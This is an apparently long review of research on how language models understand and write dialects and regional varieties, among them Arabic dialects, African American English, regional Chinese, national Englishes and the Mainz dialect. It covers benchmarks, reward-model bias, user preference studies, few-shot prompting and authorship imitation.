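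In 2026 the AMIYA shared task, a competition to improve language models' dialectal Arabic, adopted AL-QASIDA as its test. Alali and Issam (2026), in *Maastricht University at AMIYA*, report the highest ADI2 scores of any entry for Syrian and Saudi, at only 0.39 and 0.46. Their Moroccan score was higher, at 0.68. Even teams that used extra training data to make a model write dialect had not solved the problem for every dialect by this measure.

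Their experiments also show a weakness of ADI2. A version of their system based on Llama 3.2 scored 0.78 on ADI2 for Syrian, but its translations from English scored only 0.14 on chrF++, which measures how many character and word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Another version, based on the Arabic model Jais 2, scored 0.33 on ADI2 and 0.43 on chrF++. The Llama version's text was classified as more Syrian but conveyed the meaning much less well. ADI2 doesn't check whether a reply makes sense, so a model can score well by scattering dialect words through it.

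None of these Arabic studies tested a frontier model released in 2026. The strongest models they tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were released in 2025.

### How post-training can favour the standard

Robinson and colleagues point out that the Arabic answers developers use in post-training are typically in formal Modern Standard Arabic. A model trained on thousands of these answers will learn the variety along with the content.

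This default to the standard variety can be strong. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, an early study of English, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties. Two reviewers counted ten distinctive features of each variety in the messages and the replies. The replies contained 78% as many features as the messages for standard American English and 72% for standard British English, but 16% for Indian English, 13% for Nigerian, 10% for Kenyan and between 2% and 4% for the other five. For African American English, one of those five, the count fell from 63 in the messages to two in the replies.

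These percentages don't show whether GPT-3.5 could have written the varieties. About 45% of the British messages had distinctively British spellings, compared with 5% of the replies. British spelling is very common online and easy to learn, so GPT-3.5 seems to have defaulted to American English even though it could write British spellings. But *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* also found that GPT-3.5 kept more features of varieties with larger potential speaker populations. If those varieties have more text online, GPT-3.5 may have kept fewer features of the others partly because it knew them less well. The population figures were crude, since most were for whole countries, and they covered only eight varieties.

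The researchers then asked the models to match the style of the message. Native speakers judged that GPT-3.5's replies showed 6% less comprehension than before and contained 9% more stereotyping. GPT-4 did better on comprehension when it imitated the message, but stereotyping rose by another 18%. One Singaporean described an imitation as "super exaggerated Singlish". The request did bring out more dialect, then, but some of it was closer to caricature than to the way people write. (Both models are now several generations old.)

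A *reward model* could help make the standard variety the default. Developers train it on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. If standard answers consistently score a little higher than equally good dialect answers, many small adjustments will make the language model use dialect less often.

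*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 open reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Two rule-based programs converted the prompts and answers into AAE, one changing the grammar and the other the spelling. All 17 reward models were worse at identifying the better answer in the converted text, by four percentage points on average. One reward model correctly scored a refusal higher when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored an answer that gave out a number higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

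The most relevant experiment gave reward models prompts in African American English (AAE) and compared their scores for the same reply in AAE and in mainstream American English. Every reward model scored the mainstream reply higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. A language model trained with any of these reward models would learn to answer AAE in mainstream English.

However, the converted texts may exaggerate the bias. When the spelling program's developers asked AAE-speaking linguistics students to rate its output, naturalness averaged only 3 out of 5, so the reward models may have penalised awkward writing as well as AAE. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets and their mainstream equivalents. Six reward models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher and two showed no significant difference. This test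 is also imperfect, because the texts had no prompts and did not resemble a chatbot's answers, but its results are hard to reconcile with a general bias against AAE in all 17 models.

The study also did not train a language model with these reward models to see whether its AAE declined. Still, the result and the lower dialect scores of the post-trained Command models are good evidence that post-training can make models reluctant to use a dialect. How much post-training contributes to this reluctance in any current commercial model is unknown, because outsiders can't compare the base and post-trained versions.

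Some users may prefer replies in the standard variety, and such a reply is a failure only if the user wanted dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. In the ChatGPT study, one AAE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of a chatbot reproducing the dialect.

### When the model doesn't understand either

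A tendency to avoid dialect can explain a reply in the standard variety only if the model understood the message. The small models in the Arabic conversation study often understood less in dialect than in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). SILMA, for instance, scored 78% in MSA and 72% in dialect.

A benchmark of regional Chinese shows larger failures, and in stronger models. For *RegioZH*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 2,607 multiple-choice questions about expressions from Mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. For example, someone who orders *tī qiú*, literally "kick ball", in Singapore or Malaysia may be asking for Milo, a chocolate malt drink. A question may have several correct options, and a model has to select all of them and no others. The model never has to write in the regional variety, so a tendency to write in standard Chinese can't explain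 a wrong answer.

| Region | Human baseline | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 83.4% | 77.6% | 81.9% | 60.9% |
| Mainland China | 85.6% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 58.1% |
| Malaysia | 78.1% | 71.9% | 73.6% | 54.2% |
| Hong Kong | 81.5% | 61.5% | 80.8% | 39.4% |
| Singapore | 79.5% | 57.7% | 42.7% | 31.5% |

People did about equally well on the Taiwanese and Singaporean questions, but the models' averages on the two sets differed by 29.4 points. DeepSeek almost matched people on Hong Kong expressions but was far behind them on Singaporean ones. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, was the best model on the Singaporean questions but still scored almost 22 points below people.

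To test whether the models knew the expressions but failed to use that knowledge, Zheng and colleagues told five of them to act as an expert. This improved accuracy in 20 of 25 combinations of model and region, and the paper concludes that the gaps reflect "elicitation failures rather than absolute deficits". The gains are too small to support so strong a conclusion. On the Singaporean questions, the five models averaged about 37% without the instruction, some 43 points below people, and the instruction added fewer than four points. A better prompt might add more, but nothing the researchers tried explains most of the gap.

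Another check was to ask GLM-4-32B, an open model that scored above the average in every region, to explain the regional terms. Its explanations were correct for 40% of the Singaporean questions it had answered wrongly. In those cases, GLM had learned the term but went wrong elsewhere, perhaps in combining it with the rest of the conversation. In the other 60%, it apparently hadn't learned what the term meant. Some questions also depend on local customs or institutions, such as waiting times in Hong Kong's public hospitals, so not every error is a failure to understand the language.

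GLM also gave high probabilities to many of its wrong answers, especially on Singapore. A user who writes in Singaporean Chinese might get a fluent, confident answer in standard Chinese from a model that has misunderstood the question. Because a model can answer in standard Chinese whether or not it understood, researchers need to test comprehension separately before claiming that it understands a dialect and simply defaults to the standard variety.

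## What models get wrong when they write in a dialect

Even when a model writes in the dialect a user names, its text may differ from what speakers of that dialect produce. In a February 2026 study, Dunlap and McCoy counted these differences for African American English (AAE). They asked Meta's Llama-3-8B, Google's Gemma-2-27B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write in AAE. All three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones were available by the time the study appeared.

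The study compared two collections of human AAE with matching collections generated by the models. The first contained interviews with speakers from the East Coast of the United States. The second contained tweets that an automatic classifier had labeled as AAE, so some of the people who wrote them may not speak it.

Programs built on a grammatical parser then counted the sentences that contained each of seven features: habitual "be", negative concord (multiple negation), "ain't", a missing "is" or "are" ("Your mama a weight-lifter"), "done" for a completed action ("I done lost my wallet"), double comparatives ("more happier") and double modal verbs ("might can").

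### Too much and too little at once

This table gives the number of cases per 10,000 sentences in the interviews and in the text that the models wrote to match them.

| Feature | People | Gemma | Llama | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative concord | 514.9 | 188.5 | 231.4 | 22.6 |
| "Ain't" | 85.2 | 253.9 | 159.4 | 0.7 |
| Habitual "be" | 29.7 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Double modals | 25.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
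| Completed "done" | 11.4 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Double comparatives | 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Gemma used "ain't" three times as often as the people in the interviews but habitual "be" only a sixth as often. GPT-4o-mini wrote "ain't" about once in 14,000 sentences, compared with once in 117 for people. But it left out "is" or "are" more often than people did, in 633 of every 10,000 sentences rather than 355. No single correction would fix these errors, because telling Gemma to use more dialect would probably make it overuse "ain't" even more, while telling it to use less might remove what little habitual "be" it writes.

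The tweets gave a different pattern again:

| Feature | People | Gemma | Llama | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative concord | 249.8 | 71.7 | 267.3 | 205.0 |
| "Ain't" | 242.3 | 201.8 | 880.5 | 116.3 |
| Habitual "be" | 44.1 | 35.8 | 4.3 | 87.9 |
| Completed "done" | 13.5 | 13.4 | 66.1 | 3.3 |

GPT-4o-mini used habitual "be" less than half as often as people in the interview comparison, but twice as often in tweets. Llama used "done" at a sixth of the human rate in the interview-style text and five times the human rate in tweets. People also vary their usage between interviews and tweets, but by much less. Llama has evidently learned the form, since it uses "done" so freely in tweets. Perhaps it rarely uses "done" in the interview-style text because it learned to associate the word with social media, which supplies some of the African American English (AAE) in web corpora.

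Dunlap and McCoy suggest that post-training against "improper" language may have suppressed some features. They didn't test this, and GPT-4o-mini's tweets contain plenty of "ain't", which is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis.

Some of these counts are less reliable than others. The detection programs were between 96% and 100% accurate on about 500 hand-labelled interview sentences. But at the interview rate, 500 random sentences would contain only one or two cases of habitual "be", so a program that never found any would still be more than 99% accurate. The program for missing "is" and "are" was 96% accurate. A 4% error rate would produce 400 errors per 10,000 sentences, which is more than the human rate it was supposed to measure. GPT-4o-mini's apparent excess of missing verbs may therefore be partly measurement error. The counts of "ain't" are reliable because a program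 only has to find the word. The gap in negative concord between people and GPT-4o-mini is also too large for detection errors to explain.

Dunlap and McCoy drew ten random samples of 2,000 sentences to check whether the human rates were stable, and the rates barely changed between samples. They say the sentences came from interviews, but negative concord was only about 1.2 times as common as "ain't" in the samples. It is six times as common in the main interview results and about equally common in the tweets. The samples may have come from the tweets, in which case the stability of the interview rates has not been checked.

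The models in this study had instructions to write AAE, but De Timmerman and colleagues tested models without such instructions. They took 100 five-turn excerpts from the same collection of interviews and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini write the next turn, 50 times for each excerpt. The prompt included a one-line summary of what the real speaker said next and never mentioned dialect. A separate classifier checked for five AAE features and detected at least one in 7.5% of GPT-4.1 mini's turns, 7.1% of Gemini's and 5.0% of Gemini's with step-by-step reasoning switched on, compared with 14% of the real turns. With only 100 real turns, the human rate could plausibly be anywhere between 8% and 22%, so the models probably used too little AAE, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The summaries were in standard English, which may also have led the models to use it.

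The distribution behind these averages is very uneven. Gemini without reasoning produced no detectable AAE for 44 of the 100 excerpts. When a model did produce some for an excerpt, it typically did so in two to four of its 50 attempts, but for a handful of excerpts nearly every attempt contained a feature. Reasoning made Gemini much better at spotting AAE features but lowered its use of them. De Timmerman and colleagues suspect that reasoning training, which relies heavily on mathematics and code, favours standard language, though they could not check this from outside Google.

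### The wrong company

Dunlap and McCoy list people's ten most common subjects for four of the features. These lists show where the models went wrong even when the overall rate was plausible.

In the clearest case, Gemma's tweets used habitual "be" 35.8 times per 10,000 sentences, not far from the human rate of 44.1, but with different subjects. Of the ten subjects that people favoured, Gemma used the feature only with "I", and less often than people did. It never wrote "they be", "she be" or "people be", so its remaining cases must have had other subjects or none. In the interview comparison, no model used habitual "be" after "everybody" or "people", although "everybody" had the highest human rate.

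The models make the opposite mistake with "ain't". In the interview comparison, Gemma wrote "it ain't" at about eight times the human rate and Llama at more than five times, but neither ever wrote "he ain't" or "she ain't". Both had learned "she ain't", since they wrote it in their tweets several times as often as people did. As with the overall rates, the kind of text seems to determine which parts of the dialect a model uses.

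The lists contain some mistakes. In the tweets, two of the most common words listed as subjects of completed "done" are "hair" and "work". These probably come from sentences like "I need to get my hair done", which is standard English. The words listed as subjects of missing "is" and "are" include "him" and "me", presumably from phrases like "made me happy". A model that doesn't reproduce these combinations isn't making an error in AAE. The figures for habitual "be" and "ain't" have no obvious problem of this kind.

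The seven features also cover only part of the dialect, leaving out distinctive AAE words and the remote-past "been", both of which *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* included.

### Stereotyped content

Dunlap and McCoy also read the models' text and found stereotypes about African Americans, particularly about their upbringing. The stories tended to be melodramatic, with stock characters and a moral at the end, and didn't resemble natural conversation.

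The models' text was also more cheerful than the human text. On a scale from −1 to 1, average sentiment was 0.135 for the human text, 0.146 for Gemma, 0.160 for Llama and 0.260 for GPT-4o-mini. A stereotype can be positive in tone and still do harm, and a sentiment score can't detect one, so the evidence for stereotyping here is the researchers' own reading. The cheerfulness may also have affected the grammar counts, because negative concord can occur only in negative sentences and a writer who complains less has fewer occasions to use it.

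*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) found a different kind of stereotype when it asked models to speak AAE as a middle-aged African American woman. AAE speakers who read the responses commented that most sounded like a young African American man. The models could vary the strength of the dialect on request but were much worse at varying who was speaking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest to the requested character when it used light or medium dialect.

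### Filling gaps from a larger variety

Models make other mistakes in national varieties of English, which differ from American English in spelling and vocabulary as well as grammar. Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite American conversations in eight other varieties for *DialectLLM*, also circulated as MDial. The models changed "eggplant" to "aubergine" for Australians, who say "eggplant". They changed "organize" to "organise" for Canadians, who use British spellings like "colour" but keep *-ize*. They often used British spellings in Philippine English, which follows American spelling.

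A writer who assumed that English outside the United States is British would make each of these errors. When a model has learned too little about a variety, it apparently uses the rules of a larger one that seems similar.

The same tendency appears when models identify varieties. Oh and colleagues gave 17 models conversations of one to eight turns and asked which of nine varieties each was in. In a second task, the models had to choose the reply that suited the user's variety. Even the strongest models were right only around 70% of the time. They tended to mistake Canadian and Philippine English for American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English for British. Canadian was the hardest:

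| Model | Canadian conversations identified as Canadian | Identified as American |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15% | 69% |

A short conversation can be correct in several varieties at once, and the benchmark accepts any of them as the answer. Always answering "British" would therefore score 37% on one-turn conversations and 26% on eight-turn ones. On the conversations with the most dialect grammar, every model with fewer than 8 billion parameters scored lower than it would have by always answering "British". The newest of the 17 models tested date from late 2025, so the results don't cover 2026 frontier models.

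A model that guesses a user's dialect wrongly can misread a request. A British user who asks a shopping agent for "red pants" wants underwear, but an agent that assumes the user is American will order trousers. Choosing between ready-made replies, however, only approximates writing one. Oh and colleagues also had a model grade freely written replies, and the grader found more errors in grammar than in spelling or vocabulary. They place little trust in those grades because the grader has the same knowledge gaps as the models it grades.

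Giving a model explicit grammar rules can make it exaggerate the dialect. The Trans-EnV system has a language model apply the features that eWAVE lists for a variety. One of its Australian replies begins "That is sounding like a, like, exciting adventure, but!" One of its Irish sentences uses "thou", which Irish readers called archaic. Many of these features occur somewhere in the variety, but nobody uses them all in one sentence.

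eWAVE does rate how common each feature is, but only in broad categories and one feature at a time, so its ratings don't show how many features belong in one sentence. For the rural form of AAE, eWAVE's *Datapoint Rural African American Vernacular English/Invariant be as habitual marker* rates habitual "be" as "neither pervasive nor extremely rare". Oh and colleagues turn that rating into a 60% chance of applying a rule in a given conversation, a figure they describe as heuristic. They also had linguists and native speakers remove or correct many of the rules. Native speakers of six varieties preferred the results to Trans-EnV's about 99% of the time, which is a low bar given the examples above.

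### How speakers judge generated dialect

Finch and colleagues had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) rewrite the chatbot's turns in conversations with users, in settings such as healthcare and education. Each model wrote one version in light, one in medium and one in heavy African American English (AAE). With a standard English version, that made ten versions of each conversation. Twelve university students who speak AAE in their daily lives rated 95 conversations in all ten versions on 12 five-point scales.

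The standard version of the chatbot scored best on warmth, trustworthiness, apparent understanding and ease of communication. The version with light African American English (AAE) came close, and ratings fell as the dialect became heavier. Raters scored the heavy AAE version below neutral on how similar it was to them and how well its language suited its role.

This is weaker evidence against AAE than it seems. The instruction for heavy AAE specified language that outsiders would find difficult to understand, which encourages caricature. Claude's heavy version of a maths tutor said, "Look here baby, lemme peep what you been doin wit dem numbers." The students may have disliked that sentence without objecting to AAE itself. The models also rewrote only the chatbot's side of the conversation. In the published example, the pupil writes standard English and the tutor answers in AAE, so the students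 were judging a chatbot that didn't match its user's dialect.

The students also disagreed a lot with each other, with agreement between raters ranging from 0.11 to 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. Students who liked the idea of an AAE-speaking chatbot before the study gave noticeably different ratings from those who didn't.

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that supports the same conclusion. It tested 498 AAE speakers and 487 speakers of queer slang, a sociolect of LGBTQ+ communities that has borrowed heavily from AAE. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about small details, such as the colour of a watch. A simulated chatbot suggested answers in standard English for one video and in the participant's own sociolect for the other. Participants could accept a suggestion or work out the answer themselves,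 so the researchers could measure reliance from their choices.

Both groups relied more on the standard English chatbot. AAE speakers also trusted it more, found it more satisfying and less frustrating, and preferred it overall. Queer slang speakers had no significant preference. They found the standard version less frustrating, but felt a stronger social presence when the chatbot used their slang. One group's reaction therefore doesn't reliably predict another's. The task was also narrow. Participants needed a correct fact from a stranger and had little reason to care about rapport.

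*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans about when they want models to use AAE and had 228 rate text by GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral. The survey respondents generally wanted mainstream English as the default in formal settings and were more interested in AAE in informal ones, but above all they wanted to be able to choose. When the prompts included suitable examples, raters found the models' AAE about as authentic as transcripts of Black Americans' speech.

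That last result seems to conflict with Dunlap and McCoy's, but the two studies measured different things. Someone who reads one passage can tell whether it sounds plausible, but not whether the model writes "ain't" three times too often across thousands of sentences or never writes "people be". The examples in the prompt may also have improved the text.

Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans for *Should AI Mimic People?* and watched them use ChatGPT and the writing aids in Google Docs. Participants felt hurt and alienated when the software failed to recognise names and expressions common in Black communities. They were also uncomfortable when it imitated AAE, because it seemed to be making assumptions about them, and they wondered where those came from. Many still valued the tools for making their writing sound more professional. Ten of the participants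 had at least a bachelor's degree, and all 13 already used such software, so the study doesn't include people who avoid it for these reasons.

### Whether a model should mirror its user's dialect

Oh and colleagues argue that a model should understand far more of a dialect than it uses. Their linguists and native speakers rated how common each grammatical feature from eWAVE was and judged whether a model should use it in replies. They rejected up to 90% of the features for replies, depending on the variety. For example, all of them rated the filler "like" ("He was, like, very angry") as common but thought a model should not use it.

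The researchers then produced two versions of the same replies, one with every feature users might employ and one with only the approved features. Native speakers of six varieties preferred the restrained version in 81% of comparisons and the fuller one in 4%. Irish raters chose the restrained version 99% of the time. Indian raters chose it 53% of the time and had no preference in most of the remaining comparisons.

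However, the instructions steered people towards this answer. Annotators judging the features were told that users' language is not necessarily "proper" and that models should respond "in a grammatically correct manner". Raters in the comparison with Trans-EnV were told that a model generally should not use nonstandard constructions such as double negatives, and the later comparison repeated that procedure. Speakers might well have preferred the restrained version anyway, since the fuller one scattered "like" and "youse" through advice about road trips, but the size of the majority is weak evidence of what they would have chosen without guidance. Also, only one linguist judged each of the Australian, British, Canadian and American varieties of English.

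The recommendation is harder to apply to AAE, which was not among the nine varieties. An Australian reply can contain "car park" and "colour" and sound local without any Australian grammar. AAE shares most of its vocabulary and spelling with standard American English, so a reply without AAE grammar would be hard to distinguish from standard American English.

De Timmerman and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They think a model should adapt to the conversation by itself, as a person might, and that even a perfectly engineered request for dialect would be a poor solution. Speakers of the standard variety get replies in it without asking, so requiring AAE speakers to ask gives extra work to people whom these systems already serve less well.

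This is a strong argument against making everyone request dialect each time, but a weaker one for automatic mirroring. A model that mirrors automatically has to guess who it is talking to, and the confusion over Canadian English shows how unreliable such guesses can be. The interviews suggest that even a correct guess may be unwelcome. Someone who speaks AAE with friends may want a formal reply about a medical appointment.

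A setting that the user can change and the software remembers would avoid most of the guessing, and users would have to ask only once. Finch and colleagues also favour making AAE an option. The setting would need more choices than on and off, since the same person may want AAE for a joke and standard English for a cover letter. It would also be of little use unless the model could write AAE well enough to avoid parody.

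Some users explicitly ask for a dialect, as when a novelist wants dialogue between AAE speakers, and a reply in standard English fails them. When a model does write the dialect for them, the errors in rate, context and content matter most, because readers may take the result as a portrayal of how a community speaks. Dunlap and McCoy warn that better imitation could let companies profit from a community's language without crediting or paying the people who created it. They leave open whether developers should build models that write AAE as well as its speakers do.

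## What a few examples in the prompt can teach

A user who gets poor dialect from a model can add some good examples to the prompt. Five Arabic examples helped Command R+, which had apparently already learned the dialects in training. A model that hasn't learned a variety has to get the missing words and patterns from the examples. To test whether a model can do this, researchers need a variety that models have barely encountered, and the dialect of Mainz, a city in western Germany, comes close.

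### A dialect the models hardly know

Speakers call the dialect *Meenzerisch*. It includes borrowings from French and Yiddish. It is also the traditional language of the city's carnival, and German national television broadcasts the carnival speeches once a year. The number of native speakers is falling.

In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (February 2026), Bui, Mager and colleagues published the first study of how language models handle the Mainz dialect. They scanned a 1966 dictionary and extracted 2,351 dialect words with definitions in standard German. They kept 250 entries as a source of examples and 250 for choosing settings, and tested twelve open models on the other 1,851. The models had to define each dialect word and, in a separate task, produce the word from its definition. They also did both tasks with an English dictionary.

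| Task | Best model, Mainz | Average, Mainz | Average, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define a word | 6.27% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 4.24% | 86.89% |
| Produce a word from its definition | 1.51% (gpt-oss-120b) | 0.56% | 58.77% |

The production scores are probably too low. The scoring program accepted only the dictionary's spelling, though even the city's name can be spelled *Meenz* or *Määnz*, and it gave no credit for valid synonyms.

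The definition scores don't have this problem, because Llama 3.3 judged whether each answer meant the same as the dictionary's. The researchers checked 100 of these judgments and found that all 50 rejections were correct but four of the 50 acceptances were wrong, so the true scores may be slightly lower still. However, no native speakers took the test. Many people in Mainz may no longer know some of the words in a dictionary from 1966, such as *Schwollescheer* for members of a cavalry troop, so a perfect score isn't a realistic standard. The study also tested no commercial models and none newer than 2025, so the results don't cover the frontier models of 2026.

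### What the examples added

Bui and colleagues then tried to improve Llama 3.3's results by putting dictionary entries in the prompt. In one condition, they chose the entries at random. In another, they chose the entries spelled most like the word in question, measured by *edit distance*, the number of letters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other. They didn't use edit distance for production, where the model starts from a definition rather than a word.

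Another model, DeepSeek-R1, read all 250 example entries and wrote rules that connect dialect words with standard German ones. Llama 3.3 then received the rules instead of the examples. This table converts the published percentages into numbers of words.

| Material in the prompt | Defined correctly, of 1,851 | Produced correctly, of 1,851 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116 (6.27%) | 19 (1.03%) |
| Random examples | 142 (7.67%) | 23 (1.24%) |
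| Similar-looking examples | 171 (9.24%) | not tested |
| Extracted rules | 155 (8.37%) | 14 (0.76%) |

The only statistically significant gains were in definitions, from similar-looking examples and from rules. Production scores barely changed, rising by four words with random examples and falling by five with the rules.

Similarity may not have made the difference, since the prompts with similar-looking examples contained 50 entries and those with random examples only ten. The researchers also tried 50 of each on the 250 words used for choosing settings. Llama 3.3 defined 26 of those words correctly with similar-looking examples and 20 with random ones, a gap too small to prove much. If similarity did help, it may be because dictionaries contain families of related words, so a similar-looking entry may share a stem with the test word and reveal part of its meaning.

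Some of DeepSeek's rules are doubtful. To illustrate that the dialect ending *-che* corresponds to standard *-chen*, it pairs *Bobbelche* with "Bobby", which doesn't end in *-chen*. The rules improved definitions anyway, perhaps because they run from the dialect to the standard, the direction a model needs for understanding. Applying them in reverse is harder, because a model that starts from a standard word has to choose between several possible dialect vowels. One rule matches dialect *aa* with standard *ei*, as in *Gaawer* for *Geifer* ("drool"), but *Mainz*, which has the same vowel sound as *Geifer* in standard German, becomes *Meenz*, not *Maanz*.

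### Forms that other words can and can't predict

Much of a dialect corresponds to the standard language in regular ways. Bui and colleagues quote a Mainz speaker who says that *Kuldur* ("culture") is *wischtisch* ("important"), where standard German has *Kultur* and *wichtig*. Someone who has seen *wischtisch* can guess that *richtig* ("correct") becomes *rischtisch*.

According to Bui and colleagues, infinitives in Mainz end in *-ele* where standard German has *-en*. A few verbs in the prompt would be enough to reveal this pattern, but they may not show how many verbs follow it. DeepSeek's rules connect *-ele* with *-eln*, a narrower class of standard verbs. Both rules turn *sammeln* ("to collect") into something like *sammele*, but only the broad one turns *machen* ("to make") into *machele*. If all the example verbs ended in *-eln*, a model couldn't tell from the prompt which rule is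 right.

The Mainz word for "hunger" is *Schimmes*. No sound correspondence or ending turns the standard word *Hunger* into it, and a model could not work it out from the other 2,350 entries in the dictionary. The model can produce *Schimmes* only if the word appeared in its training data or appears in the prompt, as it would if the prompt included the whole dictionary.

Many words fall between these extremes. *Rachebutzer* is recognisably "throat cleaner" but means sour wine. *Aaweiderworschd* looks like "worker's sausage" but means a pickled cucumber. A model that had learned every sound correspondence could decode both words and still define them wrongly. This may be one reason accuracy stayed below 10% with every kind of help.

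*Make Every Letter Count* asked nine open models to translate single Bavarian words into standard German, using only words that resembled their translations. Llama 3.3, the best model at defining Mainz words, translated 56.3% of the Bavarian words correctly. Accuracy fell as the edit distance between the Bavarian and the standard word grew. Bavarian has its own Wikipedia, which developers have used as training data, so Llama 3.3 had probably learned more Bavarian than Mainz dialect. But if the models had simply memorised a list of Bavarian words, this distance should have affected accuracy less.

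Most of the nine models translated better when the prompt also contained an example of the Bavarian word in use. A reader who learns that somebody hadn't eaten all day and had a terrible *Schimmes* can make a good guess at the word's meaning, even if its form gives no clue. Bui and colleagues removed the example sentences from the Mainz dictionary, so their study didn't measure how much such context would have helped.

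### Why a short sample hides the rate

Examples can also mislead a model about how often to use a feature. Suppose that a feature occurs in 30 of every 10,000 sentences, which is about the rate of habitual "be" in interviews with African American English (AAE) speakers. The probability that a random sentence lacks it is 0.997. The probability that at least one of 50 random sentences contains it is therefore

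1 − 0.997⁵⁰ ≈ 0.14

So 86% of such samples would contain no habitual "be". The next table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes and three other features, using the interview rates Dunlap and McCoy counted.

| Feature (rate per 10,000 sentences) | At least one in 5 sentences | In 50 sentences | In 500 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed "done" (11.4) | 0.6% | 6% | 43% |
| Habitual "be" (30) | 1.5% | 14% | 78% |
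| "Ain't" (85.2) | 4% | 35% | 99% |
| Negative concord (514.9) | 23% | 93% | almost 100% |

The calculation assumes that sentences are independent. In real conversation, features tend to cluster, because someone talking about habits will use habitual "be" several times, so a continuous passage of 50 sentences is even less likely to contain the feature than 50 scattered ones.

People who write prompts usually choose examples that show off the dialect rather than picking sentences at random. If all five examples contain habitual "be", its rate in the prompt is more than 300 times its rate in speech. Even one case in 50 sentences is 200 per 10,000, nearly seven times the rate in speech. A 50-sentence prompt can't match the true rate, because its own rate is either zero or at least 200 per 10,000.

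A model may not copy the rate in the prompt. It might keep to a realistic rate it learned in pretraining, or the user could tell it that a feature is rare. But a model that has seen the dialect only in the prompt has no better information about the rate, and if it follows those examples, it will write a caricature.

### Imitating one person

Few published experiments give models examples of a dialect, but many give them examples of one person's writing. Imitating one person should be easier, because that person usually writes in a standard variety the model knows well. The examples mostly have to convey preferences, such as sentence length or how often the person uses exclamation marks, rather than teach new words.

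In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, could imitate 400 ordinary writers of news articles, emails, Reddit posts and blogs. Each prompt contained five texts by one writer and a neutral summary of a sixth, which the model had to write in that writer's style. As a baseline, four of the models also worked from the summary alone. The researchers then ran the results through classifiers they had trained to recognise each writer. The table shows how often the right writer was among a classifier's top five guesses.

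| Type of text | Gemini 2.0 Flash, no examples | Gemini 2.0 Flash, five examples | The authors' real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Emails | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Reddit | 19% | 36% | 90% |
| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 96% |

Examples helped with every kind of text, but a large gap remained in the informal ones. The news scores are weak evidence of style, because the classifier usually identified the right journalist even when Gemini had seen none of that journalist's work. Journalists write about different subjects, and the summary revealed the subject. A second kind of classifier, which judged whether an imitation and the real text had the same author, accepted 21% of Gemini's blog imitations with examples and 10% without.

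Going from two examples to ten made almost no difference. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise tried up to 20 excerpts per author and got its best results with five. These results suggest that the model takes a general impression from the first few texts and then stops improving. If it were gradually working out an author's habits, more text should have helped.

Choosing examples on the same topic as the target text made recognition worse. For emails, the right author was among the five guesses for 36% of imitations, down from 69%. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples on a single topic show too little of an author's range. Alternatively, the classifiers may respond to content as well as style, and random examples may supply more of the names and subjects that an author usually writes about.

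*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) used a measure that is easier to interpret. A program trained on millions of Reddit posts rated how similar two sets of blog posts were in style. The average score was 0.756 for posts by the same blogger and 0.626 for posts by two unrelated bloggers. When Qwen 3 32B imitated 50 bloggers, its texts scored 0.484 against the real posts without samples and 0.508 with five sample posts from each blogger. Even with samples, the imitations were less similar to their target than an unrelated blogger's posts were. The samples had some effect, but Qwen's own style remained much stronger.

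Sawant also had another model, GLM-4 32B, list five distinctive traits of each blogger and check the imitations for them. Posts that Qwen wrote from a description of the blogger's style showed 54% of the traits, compared with 43% for the bloggers' own posts. This could happen if Qwen turned a description of occasional habits into constant ones. Sawant attributes it to the checklist and the description coming from the same kind of summary, so that the test rewards following instructions. GLM-4 also listed quite different traits when it repeated the exercise, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

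Studies disagree on whether language models can deceive authorship software. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, found that GPT-4o's imitations did not pass as the target's writing under several kinds of prompt. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) contrasts this with 2025 work by Alperin and colleagues, in which more strategic attacks with open models succeeded in up to 78% of cases. However, an attack can exploit a particular program's weaknesses, so fooling that program does not necessarily mean the model has learned the target's style.

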